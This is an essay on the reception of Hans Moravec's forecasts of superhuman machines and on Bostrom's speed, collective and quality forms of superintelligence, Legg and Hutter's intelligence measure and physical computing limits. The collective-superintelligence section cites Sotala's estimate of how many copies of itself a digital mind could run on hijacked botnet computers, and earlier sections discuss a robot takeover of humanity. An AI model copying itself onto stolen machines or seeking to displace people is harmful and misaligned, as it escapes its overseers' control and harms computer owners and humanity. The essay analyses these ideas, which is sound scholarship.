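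Penrose was right about the resurrections, but Moravec's case for superhuman machines doesn't depend on them, and Penrose was much less dismissive of it. He wrote in The New York Review of Books that if thinking is computation, Moravec's argument "might not be an absurdly unreasonable one", but he thought biologists knew too little about the parts of the brain for an extrapolation from the retina to be very convincing.

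Penrose also doubted that "equivalence" was the right word. A spider's nervous system does the particular things that keep the spider alive. A general-purpose computer that could do all of them could also do enormous scientific calculations, which no spider can, so it would be vastly superior to a spider rather than equivalent. Penrose meant this as a criticism, but it lends some support to Moravec's expectation that machines would never be merely equal to us.

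Reviewers disagreed about what Moravec had predicted. In a friendly review of the book, Kirkus Reviews (1988) said that "the robots won't take over", because Moravec preferred a symbiosis of people and machines. Perrin (1988), in his Washington Post review, *Anything We Can Do They Can Do Better*, said that robots would take over first the Earth and then the universe. Perrin was right, because although Moravec does describe people using robot proxies and computerised glasses, he presents this as a stage on the way to a robot takeover.

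Perrin guessed that Moravec's *Mind Children* was "the most lurid book" Harvard University Press had ever published. Ten years later, readers still had trouble separating Moravec's factual material from his speculation. In *Dr. Moravec's Cabinet of Wonders*, Holt (1998) reviewed *Robot* as two books, a sober history of robotics and a "lotus-eating exercise" in speculation that sometimes made his flesh creep.

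### How soon?

Perrin took the forecast seriously because of the other book he was reviewing, Frederik Schodt's account of industrial robots in Japan. One company, Fanuc, left a factory running at night with nobody in it. Another had built a robot that did the work of three plasterers, and did it more accurately. Perrin added that computers had become a million times more powerful in forty years while people had stayed the same, and he thought it would be harder to be sceptical after the next millionfold increase. At that pace, a doubling every two years, the increase would be complete in 2028.

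The plastering robot is good evidence that machines can take over particular jobs, but poor evidence of the general ability Moravec had in mind.

In *No Loyalty to DNA*, his review for The New Yorker, Leithauser (1989) trusted Moravec for another reason. The early chapters explain that it is extremely hard to get a robot to see and move, and after such a sober assessment Leithauser felt he had to treat even the most outlandish predictions with respect. That reaction is natural, and Moravec's modesty about his robots probably won over many readers in the same way. But his experience with the robots of 1988 only partly qualified him to predict what robots would be like in 2038.

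Holt had "the gravest doubts" about the timetable and pointed to the field's record of boasting. In the 1950s, Herbert Simon claimed to have solved the mind-body problem by getting a computer to prove theorems. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, though he later denied having said it. The magazine also called Shakey, a robot that could at best move haltingly down a straight corridor, the "first electronic person".

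Earlier failed predictions are a good reason to distrust new ones, but Holt also explained why he expected progress to stay slow. He accepted that the shortage of hardware might be temporary, but he was more worried about software. Even a trivial everyday inference can draw on background knowledge about almost anything, so programmers have to artificially restrict a program to a small set of facts, and it then shows no common sense outside them. This was a serious problem in 1998 that faster chips alone would not have solved.

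Holt also doubted that anyone would pay for a robot that could do everything a human can, since producing a human is already cheap and takes no special skill. Moravec had said much the same about supercomputers, but the argument fails once the computer costs less than the person's wages, as Moravec expected it would.

Moravec was less certain of his predictions than his reviewers supposed. In *Superhumanism*, a profile for *Wired*, Platt (1995) reported that Moravec considered his picture of the future "at least 50 percent" probable. That is a bold estimate for a forecast that includes the end of human employment by about 2040, but it still allows a large chance that he was wrong.

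### Superior machines that understand nothing

In 1999 two philosophers reviewed the new wave of books on the subject, and neither was mainly interested in what machines would be able to do. Searle reviewed *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, in The New York Review of Books. He assumed for the sake of argument that computers "both can and will do everything [Kurzweil] says". He thought the question of whether people or computers were superior was "not the point at issue at all". He cared whether the machines would be conscious, and he used a version of his Chinese Room argument to deny that running a program could make them so.

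Searle argued that Deep Blue's symbols stood for chess pieces only because programmers had decided they did, and could as easily have stood for dance steps. He therefore thought that Kasparov had really lost to a team of engineers and programmers, and that Deep Blue's victory was no more of a blow to human dignity than a pocket calculator's skill at arithmetic.

Deep Blue's engineers deserve the credit, but none of them could have beaten Kasparov themselves. They had built a machine that played better than they did, which is all Moravec's thesis requires. Kurzweil complained in a letter to The New York Review of Books that Searle had attacked "a distorted caricature" of his book. He said he had discussed Deep Blue to compare how people and machines approach chess.

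Colin McGinn, a philosopher at Rutgers University, reviewed Kurzweil's book together with *Robot* in The New York Times Book Review. According to Moravec's letter in reply, McGinn called the Chinese Room argument "devastating" and found the last chapter of *Robot* "bizarre and incomprehensible". Moravec attributed the disagreement to a "chasm" between philosophers and people who work with computers. He wrote that a programmer is used to the same pattern in a computer's memory being a number one day and a snippet of sound the next, and so has no trouble believing that a pattern could also be a belief or a goal.

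That chapter deals with a problem raised by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, which Holt explained with a waterfall. If having a mind is just running the right program, it shouldn't matter what runs it. But a waterfall passes through endless different states, and with a suitable code someone could match those states to the steps of any program. The waterfall would then be running a person's mind. Putnam concluded that computation alone can't be what makes a mind. Moravec accepted the steps of the argument but concluded instead that even a rock can be interpreted as conscious. Holt wondered why, in that case, Moravec's robots would bother converting the universe into mind.

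The puzzle is real for anyone who thinks consciousness is computation, but it doesn't affect the question of ability. Whoever writes a code for reading a good chess move out of a waterfall has to know the move already, but Deep Blue could supply moves that nobody had worked out beforehand.

### Weizenbaum's moral objection

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, reacted more angrily than anyone else on record. He had come to the United States in 1936 as a Jewish child fleeing the Nazis, and was famous for ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. According to Platt, Weizenbaum complained that Moravec's *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. He had also written that Moravec was aiming at a "final solution" of the human question. In an interview in *Das Menschenbild der Künstlichen Intelligenz* ("AI's image of the human being"), Pörksen (2000) asked him to explain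 the comparison.

Weizenbaum did not expect machines to surpass humans, and thought that if they ever could, it would be many generations away. But he refused to argue about feasibility with Moravec or Minsky, calling it a losing game that might only provoke further unwelcome developments. He worried about the effect the idea was already having. He was alarmed that it circulated at the best American universities and that Harvard University Press had published it, so nobody could dismiss it as science fiction.

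Minsky had called the brain "merely a meat machine". Weizenbaum accepted that brains process information and that mechanical models of them are useful and even necessary in science, but he objected to the word "merely". He also pointed out that English uses "flesh" for living tissue and "meat" for dead tissue, which people may cook or burn. The Nazis had called Jews vermin, and this helped to make mass murder acceptable. He feared that people would lose their respect for human beings in a similar way if they learned to see one another as machines, replaceable by better machines as in Moravec's future, where the human race disappears.

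Pörksen told Weizenbaum that he did not find the analogy with the Nazis convincing, and Weizenbaum granted that his own history had suggested it. The comparison is obviously unfair to Moravec in that the Nazis picked out victims and killed them, while Moravec imagined volunteers moving their minds into robots and everyone else living on a generous pension.

But Moravec's remarks to Platt suggest that Weizenbaum was onto something real. Moravec said that progress, like evolution, is "inflicted on people", and that those who didn't want it would "get used to it". He did not think humanity would last long once machines in space outgrew those on Earth, and he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless". He did not consider this extinction, because he thought of the robots as our children, and parents do not see it as a disaster when the next generation replaces them. But most parents have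 some say in whether to have children, and under Moravec's argument, people who don't accept the robots as their children would have none.

Leithauser had a gentler version of the same worry. He suggested that people who made themselves immortal might no longer be human, and that humanity might therefore go extinct, because so much of life and nearly all of art depends on our knowing that we will die.

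None of these objections implies that machines must stay less intelligent than people, and Weizenbaum was careful not to suggest otherwise. When Pörksen suggested that people could take heart from everything the robots of the day couldn't do, Weizenbaum called the idea nonsense. He said human dignity should not depend on how well a computer plays chess, because anyone who reasons that way has made the machine the measure of the human being. This is his strongest point, and it holds however capable machines become.

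### Supporters inside AI research

Several established researchers agreed with Moravec that machines would surpass people, though some of them dreaded it. Minsky was the most prominent supporter. In his essay "Will Robots Inherit the Earth?" (*Scientific American*, October 1994), he answered, "Yes, but they will be our children". Like Moravec, he expected people to gradually replace their bodies and brains with better artificial parts.

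Minsky argued that human memory is smaller than people imagine. He cited the psychologist Thomas Landauer, who had reviewed experiments on memory and found that nobody takes in lasting information faster than about 2 bits per second. At that rate for twelve hours a day, a person would store about 3 billion bits in a hundred years:

2 bits per second × 43,200 seconds per day × 36,500 days ≈ 3.2 billion bits

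This is about 400 megabytes, which fits on a compact disc. Moravec's allowance of 100 terabytes for a humanlike machine is roughly 250,000 times larger. Landauer estimated what people can demonstrably recall, while Moravec's allowance covers the whole brain, including the parts that handle vision and movement. Minsky's figure suggests that machines could easily surpass people in memory for facts, but it leaves out most of what Moravec found difficult.

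According to Pörksen, Luc Steels, who directed AI research in Brussels, proposed calling a successor species "Homo cyber sapiens" or "Robot hominidus intelligens". Hugo de Garis, who worked on building artificial brains in Japan in the 1990s, wrote of "artilects", artificial intellects far beyond ours, and feared a war between people who wanted to build them and people who did not. Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, argued in *March of the Machines* (1997) that machines more intelligent than people would end up controlling them. De Garis and Warwick shared Moravec's prediction, but they saw it as a catastrophe, a view much closer to Weizenbaum's.

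Kurzweil, who was known for his reading machines and musical synthesisers, reached the largest audience. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did so in 1997. In his 1999 book he estimated the brain's computing power at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, two hundred times Moravec's figure, by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second. He still expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain by about 2020. In *Where Shall the Mind Look for Itself?*, Talbott (1999) reported with some disbelief that Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy the capacity of a thousand brains by 2029.

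Kurzweil therefore forecast 200,000 times as much computing per dollar as Moravec did for about the same date. The graphics card that roughly met Moravec's forecast in 2025 fell far short of Kurzweil's.

Searle pointed out a more basic weakness in his review. Kurzweil admitted that raw speed would not be enough without "the complete set of unifying formulas that underlie intelligence". He thought people had made a good start on finding these and would probably finish "in a few more decades". That was a guess, so his predicted date for intelligent machines had the same weakness that Yudkowsky later found in Moravec's.

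### Where the idea found a home

In 1993 Moravec and Vinge spoke at VISION-21, a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center in Ohio. Vinge presented his argument that superhuman intelligence would make the future unpredictable. Two years later he told Platt that Moravec "puts the rest of the technological optimists to shame", and added that he meant it as praise.

Bantam cancelled Moravec's second book, which he had written under the title *Mind Age*. Easton had already reviewed the manuscript for *Analog* and had to shelve the review. In April 1997 he posted it as *Moravec's Mind Age* to the extropians, an internet mailing list for people who hoped to use technology to overcome ageing, death and the limits of the human mind. Oxford University Press published the book as *Robot* in 1998.

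The extropians were Moravec's natural audience, but some had reservations. In a message headed *BOOK* (GBurch1, 1998), a director of the Extropy Institute, the organisation behind the list, recommended *Robot* but added that its last part, on physics, seemed a little out of place. Linksvayer reported favourably on a talk Kurzweil gave in San Francisco in January 1999, and expected that human artists would one day be "aping computer artists rather than the other way around". Another subscriber who had been at the talk thought Kurzweil took a lot for granted. Kurzweil had counted 32 doublings of computing power in the past century but assumed one every year until 2050, which would mean about 50 more, a further 10^15-fold increase.

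The *Journal of Transhumanism*, which Bostrom helped start in 1998, gave these discussions a more academic form. Its first volume included Moravec's paper on computer hardware and commentary on his reasoning by Hanson, Sandberg and others. The commentators mostly argued about numbers and bottlenecks, and they shared the assumption that machines could in principle surpass people.

Easton thought that science fiction readers found Moravec's ideas enchanting because they had met many of them before, and that other people found them terrifying because they were not used to them. He thought both sides held their views with almost religious conviction. In *Robot*, Moravec had answered nine objections to machine intelligence, in the form Turing had used in 1950, and Easton doubted that anyone could have done it more convincingly. But he thought that insisting the great advances could not happen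 was as unreasonable as predicting them with confidence. That view is sensible about the forecast for 2040, but too even-handed about whether superhuman machines are possible at all.

The idea reached a wider academic audience in April 2000, when Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist and the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, brought Moravec and Kurzweil to Stanford for a public discussion titled "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?"

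### Did anyone ask the researchers?

No survey of AI researchers' opinions on this question seems to survive from the late 1980s or the 1990s. Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, published one in 1973, after asking more than sixty British and American computer scientists when machines would reach adult human intelligence. The next known surveys date from the mid-2000s.

Leithauser offered the closest thing to a figure for expert opinion from the time of *Mind Children*. Moravec assumed that the mind is a kind of machine that other machinery could duplicate, and Leithauser supposed, in brackets, that "most experts in the field would probably agree with him". He gave no source, but may have relied on conversations or reading. Even if he was right, his remark shows only that most experts thought such duplication possible, not that they expected it to happen.

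Leithauser also recommended *The Tomorrow Makers* (1986), for which the journalist Grant Fjermedal spent months visiting AI laboratories in America and Japan. Some of the researchers he met thought they had been born slightly too early to move their minds into machines. One told him, "I'm afraid, unfortunately, that I'm the last generation to die." The book is good evidence that some researchers at leading laboratories held such beliefs before Moravec published his own, but it can't show how common the beliefs were, because Fjermedal was writing about people who held them.

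A serious university press, *Scientific American* and a NASA centre all gave the idea a platform, so it was at least respectable enough to discuss. Well-known researchers argued for and against it under their own names, but we don't know how many of their colleagues agreed with either side. The reviews and essays are also a poor guide to this, because researchers who found the subject silly had little reason to write about it, so those who did write were probably not typical.

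## In what ways could an artificial mind exceed a human one?

Moravec's supporters and critics mostly argued about whether and when machines would surpass people. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished three ways they could do so: a mind could think as we do but much faster (speed superintelligence), consist of a great many minds working together (collective superintelligence), or think better than we do (quality superintelligence). *Superintelligence 5*, a guide to the chapter for an online reading group, illustrates these with a baker, who can bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better ones. The guide also suggests that the collective form may not be a separate kind of superiority, since people form groups to get faster or better results.

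*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) had already listed four categories of advantages that digital minds would have over human ones. Digital minds here include both AI and "uploads", which are human minds copied into a computer. The four categories fit Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence fairly well.

| Sotala's category | Advantages | Bostrom's form |
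|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Faster processors, more processors, more memory | Speed, and perhaps quality |
| Self-improvement | Better algorithms, new mental abilities, no boredom | Mostly quality |
| Co-operation | Copying, shared skills, shared goals, clearer communication | Collective |
| Human handicaps | Freedom from our biases and mental shortcuts | Quality |

Sotala acknowledged that most of these advantages depend on cheap hardware or on minds that are easy to understand and modify. The neural networks of 2026 are easy to copy but hard to understand, so the co-operative advantages are easier to achieve now than the others.

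### Thinking faster

Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, and their signals travel at about 120 metres a second, according to Shortform's summary of Bostrom's book. An ordinary processor runs through about two billion clock cycles a second, ten million times a neuron's maximum firing rate. Signals inside a computer travel at roughly 200 million metres a second, nearly two million times as fast as in a nerve.

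Faster signals also allow an artificial mind to be physically larger than a human one. A nerve signal needs a little over a thousandth of a second to cross a brain 15 centimetres long, and in that time an electronic signal covers about 250 kilometres. The parts of a machine as large as a city could therefore exchange signals as quickly as the parts of a brain do.

One tick of a processor accomplishes much less than one firing of a neuron, so none of this shows that a machine could think ten million times faster than a person. In a passage reprinted in *Highlighted passages from Bostrom's Superintelligence* (2016), Bostrom estimated that simulating one neuron for one second takes about 1,000 operations with a very simple model and 1.2 million with an electrically realistic one. A processor that does two billion operations a second, one after another, could run the simple model two million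 times faster than real time but the realistic one only about 1,700 times faster, and it would be simulating just one neuron. Simulating a whole brain at 1,000 times normal speed takes 1,000 times as many operations per second, or 10^17 on Moravec's estimate.

Fast components may be more valuable for the methods they make possible than for the time they save. If a person recognises a face in half a second, neurons that fire 200 times a second have time for only about 100 steps in a row. The brain makes up for this by using billions of neurons at once. In a 1998 commentary, Moravec described the brain as "stuck with shallow masses of very slow components", and thought this ruled out solutions that a fast processor could use. A machine can carry out a billion steps in a second, each depending on the last.

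A mind that ran 1,000 times faster than ours would do a year's thinking in about nine hours. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces more extreme examples from Bostrom. At 10,000 times human speed, an uploaded mind could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and at a million times it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. The arithmetic is right if the mind never rests. A dropped teacup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, which would seem like about an hour and a quarter to the 10,000-fold mind, rather than the several hours Bostrom imagined.

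Even a small difference in speed could matter in a contest. Sotala pointed out that a mind only 10% faster than its rivals gains more than a month of extra thinking every year.

However, the rest of the world doesn't speed up along with the mind. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, a formula for how much a program gains from extra processors, and it applies equally well to a project that only partly consists of thinking. If a fraction f of the work goes n times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole goes faster by a factor of:

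1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

Steps that can't be hurried limit how much faster thinking can speed up a project, which is the general form of the bottleneck that Thorstad described. If those steps take up a tenth of a project's time and the rest is thinking, a machine that thinks 1,000 times faster than people finishes the project about 9.9 times as fast, and one that thinks a million times faster finishes it just under ten times as fast. A medical trial that has to follow its patients for two years, for example, takes at least two years, however quickly somebody analyses the results.

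So speed should bring the largest gains in mathematics and programming, where a thinker rarely has to wait for anything outside the computer. The formula somewhat understates the gains in other fields, because it assumes that the project stays the same. Sotala cites the computer scientist John Gustafson, who replied to Amdahl in 1988 that people who get more computing power usually take on larger problems. A fast mind that had to wait a month for an experiment could spend the equivalent of decades choosing which experiment to run, and might need fewer experiments.

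### Thinking in greater numbers

Groups of people can already do things that no individual can, but Bostrom's 1998 article does not count a company or the scientific community as a superintelligence. His reasons were that neither is an intellect and that both do many things worse than a single brain. For instance, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. By this standard, a collective superintelligence would have to be good at nearly everything, including replying quickly.

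Digital minds would find it much easier to increase their numbers. A human worker takes nine months of pregnancy and two or three decades of growth and education, and Sotala cites an American estimate of $216,000 to $252,000 for the first 18 years alone. A copy of a digital mind costs only the hardware that runs it, and starts with everything the original knew. Uploads could even avoid fatigue. Sotala describes a proposal to copy a worker who is rested and motivated, and to replace each tired copy with a fresh one. (This would work, but anyone who thinks that uploads are people will find it horrifying.)

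Sotala also estimated how many copies of itself a digital mind could run on stolen computers. The largest networks of hijacked machines in his sources had 350,000 members. He estimated the speed of a home computer from a volunteer project in which 290,000 computers together did about 10^15 operations per second, and assumed that future ones would be 100 times faster. At that speed, the whole stolen network would do about 1.2 × 10^17 operations per second. If a mind needs 10^13 operations per second, the network could run 12,000 copies. This result depends almost entirely on how much computation a mind needs. If it needs 10^17 operations per second, as Bostrom's count of the brain's signals suggests, the network could run only one copy.

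Companies routinely run many copies of one language model at once, and each copy starts with everything the model learned in training. But what a copy learns during a task usually stays with that copy unless somebody records it or retrains the model. Sotala imagined more thorough sharing, in which one mind masters a skill and passes it to all the others as a ready-made module. The others would skip the slow learning that each human has to go through, but this would work only for skills that can be separated from the rest of the mind.

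Large groups also spend a lot of effort on coordination. Ten workers form 45 pairs, and 1,000 workers form 499,500, so no large organisation can let everybody consult everybody else. People solve this with managers and departments, which are slow and lose information. People also have private interests. Sotala cites the economist Mancur Olson, who showed in 1965 that members of a large group have little reason to work for a common benefit that they will receive anyway. Copies of one mind that cared only about a shared goal wouldn't have this problem, and could exchange far more information per second than people can by talking. They would still have to divide up the work, which isn't always possible. According to the reading-group guide, ten people looking for one fact on the internet find it only slightly sooner than one person does. One person thinking ten times faster could find it in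 about a tenth of the time.

Copies tend to make the same mistakes. If nine advisers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of them will be right about 90% of the time. Nine identical copies that always agree will still be right only 70% of the time. Their owner could train them differently to get more variety, but would lose some of the easy co-operation that made copies attractive.

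A commenter on the reading group's page thought a million extra researchers would achieve very little. He had counted significant advances in science and technology from four lists, and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose about as much. He blamed the fall on limited attention, since scientists can't read or even notice most of their colleagues' work. Another commenter, who had worked on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, replied that the easy experiments had already been done. His own first experiment in the field had been simple, and each one since had been much harder.

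A list of famous advances is a poor measure of scientific output, because it has room for only so many entries per century. Even so, science may be held back by limited attention or by a lack of easy discoveries. If attention is the bottleneck, machines that read everything their colleagues write could get past it. If the easy discoveries are gone, extra or faster minds will help less.

### Thinking better

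*Quality superintelligence*, by Pablo and Leo, defines a quality superintelligence as one that is at least as fast as a human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent". This doesn't explain much, because it uses the word that needs defining. Bostrom relied on analogies instead. People can do things that other animals can't, and people with certain brain injuries lose particular abilities while the rest of their intelligence stays intact. Similarly, there might be abilities that no human has, and a mind with them could do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice.

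*FAQ*, an online introduction to superintelligence, remarks that no amount of extra speed would make a dog's brain equivalent to a human one. More dogs wouldn't help either. Bostrom suggested that we may be in the dog's position in philosophy, where progress on the oldest problems has been slow and unsteady. Our best philosophers may be barely able to do philosophy, like dogs walking on their hind legs. This is possible, but there are other explanations for the slow progress. The problems may be badly posed, or people may stop counting a question as philosophy once they know how to answer it, as they did with much of physics.

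A good objection to this idea is that a patient person with pencil and paper can carry out the steps of any computer program, so humans can in principle solve every problem a computer can. A participant in *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important*, a thread in the same reading group, therefore asked whether a quality superintelligence is anything more than a very fast human.

The objection is correct in principle, since a person with unlimited time and paper could follow a superintelligent program by hand. But real people have limited time and memory, and anyone who tried this would be hopelessly slow. Like the man in Searle's Chinese Room, they would only be carrying out instructions. Someone would also have to find the program first, and unlimited paper doesn't help with that.

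One way to tell quality from speed would be to give people more time. If someone who can't solve a problem in an hour could solve it in a month, a faster mind would beat them by speed alone. If they stop making progress after a month, however long they keep trying, a mind that solves the problem is better in some other way. On a graph of results against time, extra speed makes the curve rise sooner, while extra quality raises the level at which it flattens out. The test would be hard to run properly because people given years to work on a problem learn new methods, make notes and invent tools, and nobody can observe how far a human would get in ten thousand years.

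Sotala gave more concrete examples of what thinking better might involve. People see a blue object as blue in both yellow and red light, although different wavelengths reach the eye, because their visual system picks out what stays the same. Programmers have no such sense for software, so when two programs calculate the same series of numbers by different methods, they look quite different and a programmer has to work out that they are equivalent. Yudkowsky proposed that an AI could have a "codic cortex", which would perceive such equivalence as directly as people perceive colour.

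Other improvements would remove known faults. People asked how much a company will grow in five years tend to answer an easier question, how fast it has grown so far, without noticing the switch. A digital mind might be able to edit such shortcuts. It could also consider more things at once when making a decision, which is why Sotala thought extra processors could improve the quality of thought even when they didn't make it faster.

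Better algorithms can speed up computation more than faster hardware does. Sotala cites a report by advisers to the American president on a production-planning test problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. The problem is narrow and exactly defined, though, and nobody knows whether general intelligence has comparable inefficiencies to remove.

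Quality is the hardest of the three forms to define. Speed is a ratio and numbers are a count, but quality has no unit, which was also the problem with Chalmers's 10% gains in intelligence. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, from a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more broadly that the biggest problem with Bostrom's argument is how little he wrote about what intelligence is. An ability that nobody has is also hard to describe, just as a chimpanzee couldn't specify what it would need to understand algebra.

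Bostrom thought that the three forms would eventually lead to one another, because a mind with any one of these advantages could use it to develop the rest. A fast enough human-like mind, for example, could spend thousands of subjective years designing a better one. This seems right for minds that can already do research, and it makes the lack of a definition of quality less serious, because someone who can't define quality may still accept that a thousand years of extra thought would produce some of it.

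### Did evolution leave room for better minds?

Bostrom said that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", according to Quotewise, a collection of quotations. He thought we filled this niche because we got there first, not because we were especially well adapted to it.

The argument is that intelligence rose gradually among our ancestors until it reached the level that civilisation requires. Culture changes much faster than genes do, so the first species to reach that level would have built cities and computers before evolution could make it much cleverer. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, only 400 to 500 generations back, which is very little time for a brain to evolve.

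This argument gives too much weight to intelligence. People with brains much like ours lived for perhaps 200,000 years before anyone farmed, and then farming began independently in several parts of the world within a few thousand years. A changing climate and growing populations explain this better than a sudden rise in intelligence. Our ancestors may therefore have passed the minimum intelligence needed long before they made use of it. But a weaker version of the argument still holds, because nothing in their lives rewarded skill at calculus or chip design.

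The human brain also evolved under limits that don't apply to machines. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. Some anthropologists think the mother's energy supply limits pregnancy more than her pelvis does, but a machine has neither problem. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, which is a lot for an animal that may starve. And evolution had to build the brain from the cells available, which signal with chemicals and charged atoms.

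The opposing view is that evolution found a design close to the best possible. It has been refining nerve cells for more than 500 million years, and a light-sensitive cell in the eye can respond to a single particle of light. The brain's energy efficiency is even better evidence. By Moravec's estimate, the brain does 10^14 operations per second on about 20 watts, while the graphics card that reached the same speed in 2025 can draw 575 watts. If the higher estimates of the brain's computing speed are correct, its lead in efficiency is thousands of times greater.

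However, a design can only be optimal for a particular purpose, and evolution did not optimise for intelligence. *Highlighted passages from Bostrom's Superintelligence* also describes the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life, and then digests part of its own brain. Evolution keeps brain tissue only if its benefit to reproduction outweighs the energy it uses. If human brains are the best compromise for people who gathered their own food, there is reason to expect a different size to be best where energy is plentiful. A 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as five million brains. Filled with those graphics cards, it could do the work of about 170,000 brains on Moravec's estimate, or about 170 on Bostrom's figure of 10^17, even though the cards are much less efficient than brains.

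Evolution can't have tried more than a tiny fraction of the possible designs. In his exchange with Hanson, Moravec put the number of "survival experiments" behind natural intelligence at no more than about 10^18. Just 60 independent yes-or-no choices can be combined in slightly more ways than that, and a brain involves far more than 60 choices. Evolution does much better than trying designs at random because it builds on what has worked, but this also tends to keep it stuck with old solutions, since each small change has to leave a living animal.

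A simpler piece of evidence is that a few people are far better at mathematics than nearly everyone else, even though all healthy human brains share essentially one design. The typical human brain therefore falls short of what even this design allows. Bostrom imagines the brains of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill side by side, almost impossible to tell apart, as two neighbouring points in a vast space of possible minds. We can't infer from the size of this space whether better minds are common or rare in it, but we would need a strong reason to believe that the small human cluster contains the best one.

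### Legg and Hutter's measure

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence without using humans as the standard. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they began with an informal definition, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, meaning any rule that chooses the next action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
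- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. It counts if a computer program can describe it and if its total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, which they call the reference machine.
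- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit halves it, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of about one in a thousand and a 20-bit one about one in a million.
- Σ adds up the weighted rewards over all such environments, and the total, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence.

One of their environments is a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, the best plan is to guess one every time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player notices after a while and changes the guess. Environments can also be as complicated as a career in business, as long as a program can describe them.

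Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Nearly everyone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. A polynomial can also produce those four numbers and then 58, but someone who gave that answer in an intelligence test would lose the mark. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection is reasonable because Legg and Hutter's formula gives higher scores to agents that assume simplicity, and whether that assumption helps an agent depends on what the world is like.

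The weights strongly affect an agent's score. An agent that collects half the reward in a 3-bit environment and none in a 10-bit one scores 1/2 × 1/8, or 0.0625. An agent that collects all the reward in the 10-bit environment and none in the 3-bit one scores 1/1,024, which is 1/64 as much. This is why Legg and Hutter gave Deep Blue a very low score. They ranked it below a basic learning program that only records which actions have led to reward, because that program could earn a little reward in almost any environment.

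An imaginary agent called AIXI, which Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest score on the universal intelligence measure. AIXI considers every program that could be generating what it observes, drops those that contradict its experience, and gives shorter ones more weight. It then works out all possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter described it as more of a theory than an algorithm. Measuring real agents is difficult for the same reason. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness noted that a computer can only approximate the true score, so turning the measure into a practical test isn't straightforward.

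Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, studied a version of the measure in which distant rewards count for less. They pointed out that no computable agent reaches AIXI's score if the agent's future has no fixed end, but that computable agents can come arbitrarily close to it. So for every computable agent, another scores higher. This means that no machine's intelligence is an upper limit on this measure, and neither is human intelligence if a computer could in principle reproduce human behaviour, which Penrose denies.

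That result is weaker than it sounds, because the better agent might be ahead by only a trillionth of a point. Leike and Hutter's proof also uses a look-up table of AIXI's first moves, which exists but which nobody knows how to write out.

The ranking also depends on the choice of reference machine. Switching machines changes the complexity of every environment by no more than a fixed number of bits, but even 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of a million. Leike and Hutter constructed a reference machine on which a very short program describes a world that imitates ordinary ones until the agent departs from some chosen behaviour, and then never rewards it again. This world gets so much weight that the chosen behaviour scores almost the maximum, even if it consists of doing nothing. The same method could produce a machine on which an ordinary person scores almost perfectly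 and AIXI, built for a different machine, scores close to zero.

Leike and Hutter call such machines unnatural, and few people would disagree, but there is no agreed definition of a natural one. Leike and Hutter describe one serious attempt to find one, by Markus Müller in 2010, as unsuccessful. We therefore can't use the measure to determine how far above humans a machine could go, since any figure would partly reflect the choice of reference machine.

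### How far is the brain from the physical limits?

Physics sets limits on computing that don't depend on anyone's definition of intelligence. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information has to release at least a certain amount of heat:

kT ln 2

Here T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. At body temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10^−21 joules per erasure, so the brain's 20 watts would be enough for about 7 × 10^21 erasures per second. Moravec estimates that the brain actually performs 10^14 operations per second, which is 70 million times lower, and Bostrom estimates 10^17, which is 70,000 times lower.

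The true gap is probably smaller. A single arithmetic operation may erase many bits, and a signal needs more than the minimum energy to cross the brain reliably. Carlsmith also left a small chance that matching the brain takes more than 10^21 operations per second, which would put the brain close to Landauer's limit. So this calculation alone can't rule out that the brain is nearly as efficient as physics allows. But Landauer's limit applies to the computing done per unit of energy. A machine could still use more energy than the brain, and in principle a computer that avoids erasing information could use less energy per operation than the limit.

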